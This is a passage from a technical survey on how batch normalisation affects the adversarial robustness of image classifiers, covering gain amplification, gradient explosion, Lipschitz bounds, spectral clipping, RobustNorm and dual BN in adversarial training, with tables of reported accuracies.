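At inference, BN multiplies each activation by a constant and adds another constant. If an attack changes an activation by $\delta$, the output changes by

$$\Delta y = g\,\delta, \qquad g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+c}} .$$

The running mean and $\beta$ cancel out. The factor *g* is the channel's *gain*, and it is high when the channel varied little during training. With $\gamma$ = 1 and *c* = 0.00001, a common default, a channel with a running standard deviation of 2 has a gain of 0.5, so a change of 0.02 shrinks to 0.01. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a gain of 95, and the same change grows to 1.9. The highest possible gain with these settings is $1/\sqrt{c}$, or 316, for a channel that never varied.

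A high gain does no harm by itself. In the low-variance channel, a change of 0.02 is twice the usual spread both before and after BN, because BN magnifies the ordinary signal as much as the attack. If BN magnified everything equally, the logits would all grow together and the network's predictions would stay the same.

BN may do harm by putting all the channels on the same scale. Without BN, a channel that hardly varies adds little to the next layer's sums unless training gives it large weights. With BN, it has the same spread as the other channels (for equal $\gamma$), so an attacker can change it by 0.02 and get the same result as changing the higher-variance channel by nearly 4. The regression model of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues shows the same effect, with normalisation shifting weight towards low-variance features.

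### Why smaller weights don't reduce the amplification

Shrinking the weights before a BN layer seems an obvious remedy, but BN mostly cancels it. Suppose the channel's activation is a weighted sum $w\cdot u$ of the previous layer's outputs *u*, which have covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A change to *u* of L2 size *r* can alter the BN output by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\|w\|\,r}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w + c}} .$$

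If we ignore *c*, halving *w* halves both the numerator and the denominator, so the expression depends only on the direction of *w*. It is large when *w* points along a direction in which *u* varies little.

The table shows this for a channel with one weight and one input with a standard deviation of 0.1. Again, $\gamma$ = 1 and *c* = 0.00001.

| Weight | Channel variance | BN gain | Weight × gain |
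|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 302 | 3.0 |

Cutting the weight to a tenth raises the gain almost tenfold, so the overall amplification falls by only 5%. Smaller weights noticeably reduce the amplification only when the channel's variance falls to about the size of *c*.

This cancellation happens during training, when the statistics follow the weights. Shrinking the weights of a finished network without updating its running statistics would shrink its activations. Weight decay on these weights therefore does little to limit amplification directly, but it does change training, because smaller weights receive larger gradients and so change direction faster. Penalising $\gamma$, or weights that no BN layer follows, does reduce the gain, which is presumably why weight decay still helped the BN networks on MNIST.

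### Exploding gradients at initialisation

If each layer amplifies a change slightly, a deep network could amplify it enormously. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) studied this in fully connected networks before training. They used mean-field theory, which assumes infinitely wide layers, so the effects of individual random weights average out and a few equations describe the whole network. They found that gradients grow exponentially with the network's depth and are largest near the input. No choice of activation function or initial weight variance removes this growth, and they conclude that BN itself causes it.

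For networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, a short calculation gives the rate. Assume a large batch in which the normalised activations behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. After ReLU, their mean square is 1/2 and their squared mean is $1/(2\pi)$, so the mean accounts for a share of $1/\pi$, or 32%, of the mean square. The next layer's weights turn this mean into an offset that is the same for every image. BN subtracts the offset and stretches what remains, 68% of the total, back to a variance of 1. An unnormalised ReLU network with suitable starting weights keeps the total constant and its gradients stable, but with BN the squared gradient grows at each layer by a factor of

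$$\frac{1}{1-1/\pi} = \frac{\pi}{\pi-1} \approx 1.47 .$$

The length of the gradient grows by the square root of this, about 1.21 per layer. Over 20 layers, the growth is

$$\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\right)^{20/2} \approx 46 ,$$

and over 40 layers it is about 2,100. That fits the limit of roughly 40 trainable layers that Galloway and colleagues found in fully connected BN networks. The calculation doesn't depend on an image changing its own batch's statistics, so running statistics that matched the data would give the same growth.

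The finite width of real networks hardly weakens the result. In *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width*, Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2022) found mean-field predictions very accurate for fully connected networks with BN. Their bound on the error for these networks depends only on width, whereas without BN the error grows with the ratio of depth to width.

However, Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* that a BN network with linear activations can avoid this growth if the input batch has full rank, which roughly means that no image in the batch is a combination of the others.

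The larger problem is that the gradient explosion lessens almost as soon as training begins. Yang and colleagues observed that gradients in different layers became far more similar in size after a single training step. The trained networks of Galloway and colleagues also show no sign of exponential growth. If the gradient grew by a factor of 1.21 per layer, it would be about three times larger with 19 layers than with 13, yet their BN networks of those depths did about equally well under the same attack. The explosion may influence where training starts, but it doesn't show how sensitive a trained classifier is.

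### A smoother loss with steep inputs

Growing gradients are compatible with the smoother loss that Santurkar and colleagues found with BN, because that smoothness concerns changes to the weights, and BN affects weights and inputs differently. If we ignore *c*, the gradient with respect to a normalised channel's inputs is proportional to $w/\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is proportional to the length of *w*, the length cancels. Doubling the weights therefore halves the weight gradient but leaves the input gradient unchanged.

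Training can thus reach weights where the loss is flat without making the network less sensitive to changes in its input pixels. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* describes BN reducing the gradient with respect to a layer's input, which happens when the gain is below 1.

### Exponential growth from nearly identical inputs

The mean-field result describes typical random networks, whereas Soleymani and colleagues looked for the worst case. They used the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated set of inputs. They proved that this constant can grow exponentially with depth even if no weight matrix can lengthen its input.

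In this setting, the input is a whole batch, written as a matrix with one row per image and one column per channel. Each layer multiplies the matrix by an *orthogonal* weight matrix, which rotates or reflects the rows without changing their length. It then divides each column by its length, which is BN without the mean subtraction. The network has no activation function. For every depth $m$, some choice of orthogonal weights gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least $Ce^{am}$, where $C$ and $a$ are positive constants that don't depend on $m$.

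The proof tracks two batches that start very close together.

1. Choose a square batch $X_0$ whose columns all point in almost the same direction. It has full rank, because no column is an exact combination of the others, but only just.
2. Remove the weakest component of $X_0$ to get $Y_0$, whose columns are exactly dependent. The distance between the two batches is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the proof makes $\varepsilon$ exponentially small in *m*.
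3. Pass both batches through the same *m* layers. By a result of Meterez and colleagues, a random rotation followed by normalisation brings the columns of a full-rank batch closer to perpendicular on average. At least one rotation must do as well as the average, so choose such a rotation at every layer. After *m* layers, the columns that began as $X_0$ are nearly perpendicular.
4. Rotating the rows and rescaling the columns can't create a missing direction, so the columns that began as $Y_0$ are still dependent.
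5. A batch with nearly perpendicular columns lies at least a fixed distance from every batch with dependent columns. Dividing that distance by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ gives a ratio that grows exponentially with *m*.

A smaller example shows the link with the gain of a low-variance channel. It has two images, two channels and weights that leave the channels unchanged. In one batch, the images have activations (1, 0) and (0, 0.000001). In the other, they have (1, 0) and (0, 0). Each layer adds *c* = 0.00001 to each column's squared length before taking the root, as the usual form of BN does with the variance. The first layer raises 0.000001 to 0.00032, the second to 0.10 and the third to almost 1. The corresponding zero in the other batch stays at zero, so three layers turn a difference of one millionth into a difference of almost one.

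Without *c*, a single layer would be enough. It would stretch any nonzero column to full length, however short, so the ratio would have no upper limit. The constant limits how much each layer can stretch a column, in this example to a factor of 316. Smaller differences then need more layers, so the exponential rate is more informative for BN with the constant than for the simplified version in the theorem. Soleymani and colleagues note that the result holds for both.

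They also extended it to BN with mean subtraction and to ReLU networks. The ReLU extension is narrow because it sets $\beta$ to 2 in every channel. All the activations are then positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the network still behaves like a linear one.

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, so they added a simple linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the two final outputs. The clean batch $Y_0$ then lies a fixed distance from the boundary on the correct side, while the exponentially close batch $X_0$ lies on the wrong side. This gives an adversarial example, although they chose both the weights and the boundary to produce it.

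The same construction can also make the loss exponentially steep in the weights, if the input is fixed and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are built into two versions of the first layer's weights. This is compatible with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, because they measured the loss near the weights that training visited, whereas the theorem concerns specially chosen weights that training might never approach.

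### Noise that adds new directions

In the construction, the clean input has low rank and the perturbed one has full rank. Soleymani and colleagues therefore predict that noise will do more damage if it adds directions the clean input lacks. They test this on single images, treating each image's grid of pixels as a matrix.

An image in which every row repeats the same pattern at a different brightness has rank 1. Real images are more complicated but close to low rank. A CIFAR-10 channel is a 32 by 32 matrix with 32 components, and the first few account for most of its energy (the sum of its squared values). MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images have a similar structure.

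The tests compared four kinds of noise:

- Pixel noise draws a separate random value for every pixel and adds many new components.
- Singular-value noise changes only the strength of the components that the image already has.
- Row noise and column noise each draw one random vector and repeat it across the image, which adds at most one component.

At each noise level, all four kinds of noise had the same total energy before clipping to the valid pixel range. For example, a noise level of 0.1 on a 28 by 28 image means an L2 norm of 2.8. The networks were a ResNet56 already trained on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all with BN.

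Singular-value noise was the least harmful in all these tests. Accuracy, confidence and the margin of the correct class fell sooner under the other kinds of noise. In one case, singular-value noise made a handwritten 5 look more like an 8, but the network still classified it correctly with high confidence. Barely visible pixel noise made the network misclassify the same digit.

But rank alone can't explain these results. Row and column noise also did serious damage, although it raised the images' effective rank only slightly and sometimes lowered it. The results better fit a looser version of the prediction, in which noise does harm by adding patterns that the image doesn't already contain, as even a single repeated random row usually does.

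Singular-value noise might also do less damage for a reason that doesn't involve BN. The border of an MNIST image is black, and singular-value noise leaves an all-black row black. The other kinds of noise add brightness where the training images never had any, which might confuse any classifier. The tests without BN are therefore more important than the ranking of the four kinds of noise. The sharp drop in accuracy that set the BN networks apart was clearest on MNIST under pixel, row and column noise, while singular-value noise did comparatively little damage. This result gives the prediction some support, but only from small networks on simple images.

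### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that extreme amplification is possible, but not that it occurs in trained networks. In a numerical check with two channels, Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights layer by layer to favour the effect. As depth increased, the ratio for the constructed pair grew exponentially, as predicted, but the median and 95th percentile for random pairs of nearby inputs stayed almost flat.

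Flat results for random pairs don't settle whether batch normalisation amplifies adversarial perturbations, because an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. PGD might find rare directions that random sampling misses. A more relevant test would use weights from ordinary training and search for the worst pair with an optimiser.

In the theorem, each layer also recomputes its statistics for each batch, which matters more. The two batches separate because each layer divides by the column lengths of the batch it receives, so a tiny column in $X_0$ grows while a missing component in $Y_0$ stays missing. At inference, the running statistics are fixed, so each BN layer applies the same gain to every input. A network without activation functions is then a single affine map, which stretches a given perturbation by the same amount for every input, whether or not the perturbation raises the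 input's rank.

Fixed statistics also limit the amplification in such a linear network. If the running statistics match the training data and $\gamma$ is 1, each output channel has a variance of at most 1 over that data. If *s* is the standard deviation of the data along the direction in which it varies least, an input change of L2 size 1 can alter an output channel by at most 1/*s*. This limit can be large, since *s* = 0.01 allows a factor of 100, but it comes from the data and doesn't grow with depth. ReLU networks have no such simple limit, and the mean-field calculation shows that their gradients can grow even with fixed statistics.

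The image experiments use trained networks, but they change the rank of one image's pixel grid, whereas the theorem concerns the rank of a batch matrix with images as rows and channels as columns. The two ranks are loosely related in a convolutional network, where BN averages over positions as well as images, so a single image supplies many rows. They are still different quantities, and Soleymani and colleagues offer the connection as an analogy supported by experiments.

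They also used random noise throughout these experiments, not PGD or another optimised attack. A network can be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack, as the ImageNet results for deep VGGs showed. The noise experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness.

### Limiting the gain directly

If BN makes networks vulnerable by amplifying input changes, limiting its gain should reduce the vulnerability. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, come closest to testing this. They control each layer's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input in L2 distance. For a BN layer with fixed statistics, this is the largest channel gain. The product of successive layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole stack, though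 the true value may be much lower.

The FastClip method checks a layer during training and lowers its largest stretching factor whenever it exceeds a target, without changing the smaller ones. Some earlier methods divided all the layer's weights by the same number, which also shrinks the factors that didn't exceed the target.

Clipping the convolutions alone had a smaller effect than expected. In a two-layer network on MNIST, BN's spectral norm rose as the limit on the preceding convolution's norm was tightened, and their combined norm fell only slightly. The cancellation between weights and gain predicts this. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, some pairs of convolution and BN layers had a combined norm well above 1, even though the convolutions' norms were limited to 1.

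They then tried three ways of dealing with BN: clipping each BN layer separately to a norm of 1, clipping each convolution together with the BN layer after it, and removing BN. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack took 50 steps, and "CW" is their Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with BN | 94.8 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
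| Convolutions clipped, BN left alone | 95.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Convolutions and BN clipped separately | 90.6 | 26.0 | 41.5 |
| Convolutions and BN clipped together | 94.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Convolutions clipped, BN removed | 92.1 | 41.4 | 56.3 |

The PGD results offer little support for the amplification view. Once the convolutions are clipped, removing BN raises accuracy by 17 points, but clipping BN separately raises it by only 1.5 points. Both changes give the network about the same upper bound on amplification, so that bound can't explain the remaining 15 points. Robustness also depends on the margin between the logits, and a network with low amplification may have small margins. Separate clipping clearly made training harder, since clean accuracy fell by almost 5 points.

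Clipping each pair of layers together avoided most of that loss, but the test is incomplete because the combined norms had not yet reached their target of 1, and BN's own norm could rise to about 10. Clipping in pairs improved PGD accuracy by half a point, well within the 1.6-point spread between runs.

The CW results look much better for the view, since separate clipping recovers 17 of the 32 points that removing BN gains, but they are harder to trust. The attack balances the size of the perturbation against the change in the logits, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues list 0.02 as the balancing constant. If they kept it fixed, a network with smaller logits would look more robust than it is. Dividing every logit by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged but makes the attack's logit term ten times weaker, so the attack may stop before it finds a successful perturbation. Clipping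 limits how fast the logits can change, so it could also make a network look more robust than it is.

On MNIST, clipping the convolutions while keeping BN raised accuracy under PGD from 15.3% to 47.9%, and removing BN as well raised it to 78.5%, with little change in clean accuracy. These figures are noisy, with a spread of 9 points for the standard network and 5 for the clipped one.

Both datasets lack a control network with neither BN nor clipped convolutions, which is needed to separate the effect of removing BN from the effect of clipping. Removing BN often improves robustness in ordinary networks, so the best result in the table may combine that benefit with a separate one from clipping. The figures therefore can't show that BN was cancelling the benefit of clipping.

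The more complex Deep Layer Aggregation network would not train without BN under the default settings, whichever clipping method the researchers used. With BN, clipping its convolutions raised accuracy under PGD only from 21.7% to 22.5%. Clipping BN separately gave 23.4%. Clipping the pairs together gave 25.9%, with a clean accuracy of 95.0%, slightly above the standard network's 94.8%. This makes it the most encouraging PGD result for controlling BN without removing it, although the gain is only about 4 points.

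*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* reprints these figures, so it doesn't confirm them independently. It adds a test on three ResNet-18s without BN. Stricter clipping made each network more robust, but attacks also transferred more often between networks, which the thesis attributes to more similar decision boundaries. If BN raises amplification, this could help explain why attacks made on BN networks transfer poorly. These networks can't test that explanation because none had BN.

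### James–Stein estimates

Another intervention changes the statistics that determine the gain. BN estimates a mean and a variance for every channel in a layer. James and Stein showed in 1961 that, when estimating three or more means at once, pulling all the estimates towards a common point reduces the total squared error on average. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* applies this idea to BN.

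The method pulls the estimated means towards zero, which affects only the constant that BN adds. The gain depends on the new variance estimate,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{JS}} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat\sigma^2 + \tilde c\,V ,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the channel's ordinary variance, *n* is the number of activations behind it, and *V* is the geometric mean of the variances of all the channels in the layer. The added term works like the constant *c*, but its size follows the layer's typical variance. It therefore affects low-variance channels most, and these are the ones with high gain.

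The largest allowed value of $\tilde c$ is roughly 4/*n*. With 64 channels, a batch of 128 images and a 32 by 32 grid, *n* is 131,072 and this limit is about 0.00003. Suppose that *V* = 1, $\gamma$ = 1 and one channel has a variance of only 0.0001. If we ignore *c*, the correction at this limit lowers that channel's gain from 100 to 88. In a later layer with an 8 by 8 grid, the gain falls to roughly 40. The gain of a channel with typical variance hardly changes in either case.

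The paper claims that the new layer has a smaller local Lipschitz constant than ordinary BN. This is true for most channels, but not for those whose variance is more than about four times *V*. In those channels, the factor *n*/(*n* + 1) lowers the estimated variance by more than the added term raises it, so the gain increases by a negligible amount.

In the main theorem, the shrunken estimates stay more accurate than the usual ones under an attack modelled as zero-mean random noise, independent of the data. PGD perturbations are neither random in this sense nor independent of the image, since the attacker computes them from the gradient at that image. More accurate statistics also don't necessarily make a classifier more robust. If the running statistics are fixed at test time, an attack can't change them, so any benefit must come from the different gains or from what the network learned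 during training.

The paper reports better accuracy, with and without attacks, on CIFAR-10, brain scans and street scenes. This is consistent with the amplification view, because the correction reduces the highest gains. But the correction also changes the means and how the network trains throughout. Training one network with only the variance correction and another with only the mean correction would show whether the lower gain explains the improvement.

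## The view that clean and attacked images need different statistics

After standard training, a BN layer's running statistics describe only clean images. If an attack shifts a channel's mean or variance, the layer subtracts the wrong mean or divides by the wrong standard deviation, and the error carries into every later layer. Some researchers blame this mismatch for the vulnerability of BN networks. Others argue that when adversarial training mixes clean and attacked images, a single set of statistics may fit neither.

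### Wrong running statistics after standard training

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, looked for this mismatch in a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They passed batches of attacked images through the network and compared each channel's mean and variance with the stored values. The two differed, and the mismatch tended to appear in the same channels in every batch.

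They then kept the weights and affine parameters the same but replaced each BN layer's running statistics with the mean and variance of the current batch of 128 attacked test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with running statistics and then with batch statistics. The ImageNet network is a ResNet18.

| Dataset | Budget in levels | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 99.2 / 99.1 | 7.7 / 69.3 |
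| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 93.7 / 93.6 | 1.5 / 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 92.1 / 87.2 | 23.1 / 46.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 68.9 / 58.7 | 7.3 / 18.5 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 62.7 / 63.5 | 4.4 / 19.0 |

On CIFAR-10, using batch statistics instead of running statistics doubled accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 points. After adversarial training, the relative gain under attack fell from 102% to 31%. This fits the hypothesis that clean and attacked images need different statistics, because adversarial training makes the running statistics reflect attacked images as well.

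But another result from the same study fits this view badly. Networks with layer normalisation, Fixup or no normalisation have no running statistics for an attack to invalidate. On CIFAR-10 they scored 30.1%, 39.0% and 29.0% under PGD, against about 23% for BN. If wrong statistics were the whole problem, switching to batch statistics should raise the BN network to roughly the level of the other three. It reached 46.6%, so the switch must do something else too.

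One possible explanation is that batch mode weakens the attack. Each image's output then depends on the other 127 in its batch, so a perturbation computed against fixed statistics may miss once the statistics move. An attacker who knows this can compute gradients through the batch statistics. Awais and colleagues report neither the number of PGD steps nor any attack adapted to their change. Their PGD looks weak even against ordinary BN networks. Their VGG11 with BN kept 63.6% accuracy, apparently at a budget of 5 levels, while Benz and colleagues measured almost exactly the same accuracy for a VGG11 with BN at 1 level.

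The fix also depends on what else is in the batch. One attacked image among 127 clean ones barely changes the batch statistics, so the supposed mismatch remains. With small test batches, the BN network's accuracy collapsed.

### RobustNorm

Awais and colleagues wanted a layer that would keep the benefit without needing large test batches. *RobustNorm* subtracts the mean, as BN does, but divides by a power of the range:

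$$y_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{r^{\,p}}, \qquad r = \max_i x_i - \min_i x_i .$$

They set *p* to 0.2 because training converged faster with that value. The activations in the earlier example, 3, 9, 11 and 17, have a mean of 10 and a range of 14. Since 14 to the power 0.2 is about 1.7, the layer outputs −4.1, −0.6, 0.6 and 4.1, compared with BN's −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 before the affine parameters.

The next table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, first with BN and then with RobustNorm, after standard training.

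| Network | Dataset | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet38 | CIFAR-10 | 20.8 / 72.3 | 12.7 / 29.2 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 26.3 / 67.5 | 12.5 / 32.2 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 62.8 / 78.2 | 42.9 / 61.6 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 51.5 / 79.3 | 30.1 / 50.1 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 4.4 / 20.5 | 3.4 / 22.8 |

Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 1.3 points. However, the ImageNet rows compare BN using running statistics with RobustNorm using batch statistics. BN with batch statistics had already reached 19.0% under PGD, so the new formula accounts for very little of that gain. The formula seems to add more on CIFAR-10, where ResNet38 with BN reached 52.5% using batch statistics, 20 points below RobustNorm. A RobustNorm variant that stores the mean from training did about as well as the original on ResNet38 (72.5%), though it apparently still takes the range from the test batch.

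RobustNorm might also work for a reason unrelated to shifted statistics. With *p* = 0.2, it rescales activations only weakly. If a channel's activations become ten times larger, BN cancels the change almost completely, while RobustNorm's output grows 6.3-fold. For a channel with a range of 0.01, RobustNorm's gain is 2.5, while BN's is at least 169 (with $\gamma$ = 1 and *c* = 0.00001), because a standard deviation can't exceed half the range. RobustNorm therefore removes most of the extreme gains that, according to the amplification view, make networks vulnerable to attack.

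The size of the improvement is doubtful. ResNet38 with RobustNorm is 43 points less accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack than under PGD, compared with 8 points for the same network with BN. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so it may have made larger changes to the images, but PGD may also have missed adversarial perturbations within its budget. Without results from AutoAttack or an attack designed for RobustNorm, 72.3% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and probably a loose one.

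### Clean images in adversarial training

Xie and Yuille (2019) made the better-known version of the argument in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They used 128 GPUs to train a ResNet-152 on ImageNet against perturbations of up to 16 levels. The training attack used 30 steps of PGD to push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The test attack was of the same kind but took 2,000 steps.

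Mixed adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and attacked images, gave a robust accuracy of 20.9%. The clean images were then removed from each mini-batch in stages of 20%, while the attacked ones were left unchanged. With no clean images, robust accuracy was 39.2%, which is 18.3 points higher. Only the network trained without clean images levelled off in accuracy as the test attack took more steps, and the mixed network's accuracy was still falling.

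Xie and Yuille explain this with the *two-domain hypothesis*, which holds that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions. Suppose the activations in one channel have a mean of 0 for clean images and 2 for attacked images, each with a variance of 1. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. After normalisation, the clean activations have a mean of −0.71 and the attacked ones 0.71, each with a variance of 0.5. Neither group has the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that BN is supposed to provide.

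Removing the clean images stops the statistics from being mixed, but it also removes the clean loss, so the network no longer has to fit two kinds of image at once. To test the statistics more directly, Xie and Yuille kept the clean images and used *dual BN*, in which every BN layer has two copies. Clean mini-batches go through one copy and attacked mini-batches through the other, and both use the same weights everywhere else. At inference, someone has to choose a copy without knowing whether an incoming image has been attacked.

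With the copy for attacked images, robust accuracy was 38.3%, nearly as high as with pure adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 64.4%. With the copy for clean images, clean accuracy was 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% from standard training. Plots of the running statistics of 20 channels in one block showed clear differences between the copies, with larger means and variances for attacked images.

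Replacing BN with group normalisation, which computes statistics for each image separately, also seemed to solve the problem. After mixed training, robust accuracy was 39.0% and clean accuracy was 67.5%.

The results for weaker training attacks are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, against the same 2,000-step test attack.

| Steps in training attack | Attacked images only | Mixed, one BN | Mixed, dual BN |
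|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 38.3 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 36.8 | 3.2 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 0 | 31.2 |

The network with one BN loses its robustness when the training attack is weaker. If the trouble were a gap between two distributions, a weaker attack should narrow the gap and help this network, or at least not destroy its robustness. The network may be learning to recognise the images its own training attack produces and handling them separately from clean ones, in which case it wouldn't recognise the images a longer attack produces. None of these experiments tests that directly.

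Xie and Yuille also found a mismatch between training and inference statistics that matters a little even when every training image is attacked. Under pure adversarial training, the batch means settled close to the running means, but in some channels the batch variances did not settle close to the running variances. Using the running statistics for the last 10 epochs of training, as the layer does at inference, raised robust accuracy by another 3.0 points. The same change added 1.6 points to dual BN.

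### AdvProp

Dual BN came from *AdvProp*, a method that Xie et al. introduced in 2019 to improve accuracy on clean images by training on attacked ones as well. The network uses separate BN layers for the two kinds of image during training, and only the clean layers at inference. The attacked images act as a regulariser, and nobody expects the finished classifier to resist attacks.

With ordinary BN, adding attacked images to the training data often lowers clean accuracy, especially if the network is small or the attack is strong. The AdvProp paper attributes this to badly estimated statistics, and Xie and Yuille give a similar explanation for limited robustness.

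In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) got the AdvProp benefit from a network without batch statistics, the vision transformer ViT-B16. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 82.64% with standard training, 83.63% with training on clean and attacked images using separate layer-normalisation scales and shifts, and 82.37% with training on both using the same parameters throughout. Some separation between the two kinds of image therefore helps, even when there are no batch statistics to separate.

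### Statistics or affine parameters

Each copy in dual BN has its own mean and variance and its own affine parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Xie and Yuille attributed their result to the separate statistics, but their experiment would have come out the same way if the separate affine parameters had caused it.

Rebuffi and colleagues separated the effects of the statistics and the affine parameters in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4 levels. When clean and attacked images shared both, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. Dual BN kept it above 34%. A third network, which computed shared statistics from both kinds of image but kept separate affine parameters for each, matched dual BN.

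They also repeated the test with group and layer normalisation, which compute statistics for each image separately. Both networks were unstable and ended with far less robustness than dual BN when clean and attacked images shared affine parameters, but matched it when each type of image had its own.

This contradicts Xie and Yuille's good result for group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack. They argue that the earlier test was easier to pass because its attack had to push an image towards one random class out of 1,000, which is harder than pushing it towards any wrong class. The training attack might matter too. Rebuffi and colleagues normally use two steps, whereas the earlier study used 30, and in that study short training attacks ruined the network with one BN.

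Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, ran a fuller comparison, testing separate statistics alone and separate affine parameters alone. They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and attacked images, using a 10-step attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where a network had separate statistics or affine parameters, it used the set for attacked images at inference.

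| Statistics | Affine parameters | Clean, 8 levels | AutoAttack, 8 levels | Clean, 16 levels | AutoAttack, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | shared | 88.1 | 7.0 | 93.7 | 0.5 |
| separate | separate | 82.8 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 |
| shared | separate | 81.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 23.4 |
| separate | shared | 85.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 | 10.6 |

Separating either the affine parameters or the statistics is enough at 8 levels, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the 1.7-point difference between single figures is too small to rank them. At 16 levels, separate affine parameters are still enough, but separate statistics do much worse. "Affine parameters matter more" is therefore a fair summary only for the larger budget.

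At 8 levels, switching the network with separate statistics and shared affine parameters to the clean statistics at inference raised clean accuracy to 89.2% and left the AutoAttack score at 43.0%. That is a better balance than dual BN achieved with either copy. At 16 levels, the same switch eliminated the network's robustness.

Testing with 10-step PGD alone would not have revealed the effect. Under that attack, the fully shared network scored 49.8% at 8 levels and 29.9% at 16, within 2 points of dual BN both times. The shared network's 7.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, also undermines an exception that Xie and Yuille allowed. They reported that ordinary BN copes with mixed training at budgets as small as 8 levels, and cited earlier work that found the same on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They reasoned that the two distributions lie closer together in these cases.

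Dual BN layers can be useful even without clean images. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a defence that uses separate BN layers for lightly and heavily altered images during adversarial training. Here too, separating either the running statistics or the affine parameters was enough, although separating both worked best.

### How different the statistics really are

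If attacked images had very different statistics, normalising them with clean statistics during training should make the network less robust. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a network on attacked images only, but taking each layer's mean and variance from clean images, which were not otherwise used to update the weights. Robust accuracy was about the same as usual. They then swapped the statistics in mixed training, so that attacked images used the clean ones and clean images the attacked ones. At 16 levels, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.4%, against 22.5% for ordinary dual BN in the same comparison.

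The remaining evidence is Xie and Yuille's plot, which showed clearly different statistics in the two copies. Zhang and colleagues point out that the copies also had different affine parameters in earlier layers, which change the activations that later layers measure. Suppose an early BN layer has $\gamma$ = 1 in the clean copy and 2 in the attacked copy, with $\beta$ = 0 in both. The same image then leaves that layer with activations twice as large in the attacked copy. If a convolution without biases follows, the next BN layer records twice the mean and standard deviation.

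They therefore recomputed the statistics with the affine parameters held fixed. Clean and attacked images now gave almost the same means and variances in the 20 channels they plotted, and the distance between the two sets of statistics was small in every layer. Changing the affine parameters while holding the images fixed reproduced the large gap.

The same method shows what matters at inference. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent for a finished dual-BN network at 8 levels.

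| Affine parameters | Where the statistics come from | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| attacked | attacked images, same affine parameters | 46.2 |
| attacked | clean images, same affine parameters | 46.6 |
| attacked | clean images, clean affine parameters | 9.2 |
| clean | clean images, same affine parameters | 0.1 |
| clean | attacked images, same affine parameters | 0.0 |

Statistics from clean images work as well as statistics from attacked images if the network computes them with the affine parameters it will use. The results in the third row are much lower because the statistics there describe activations that this version of the network never produces. With the clean affine parameters, no choice of statistics gives any robustness.

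However, the affine parameters can't produce robustness by themselves. When Xie and Yuille retrained the BN layers of a cleanly trained network on attacked images, its robust accuracy was 0%. When they retrained only the BN layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to about 73%. The shared filters need adversarial training first, and the BN layers can then switch the network between two ways of using them.

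All of this concerns networks whose training included attacked images. Awais and colleagues made their claim about standard training, for which the most relevant evidence is a comparison with random noise. Zhang and colleagues took a ResNet18 trained on clean images and perturbed its inputs by up to 16 levels, either at random or with an attack. Both shifted the BN statistics by about the same amount, but random noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero. The network kept most of its accuracy under random noise, so a shift of that size can explain only a small part of the damage from the attack.

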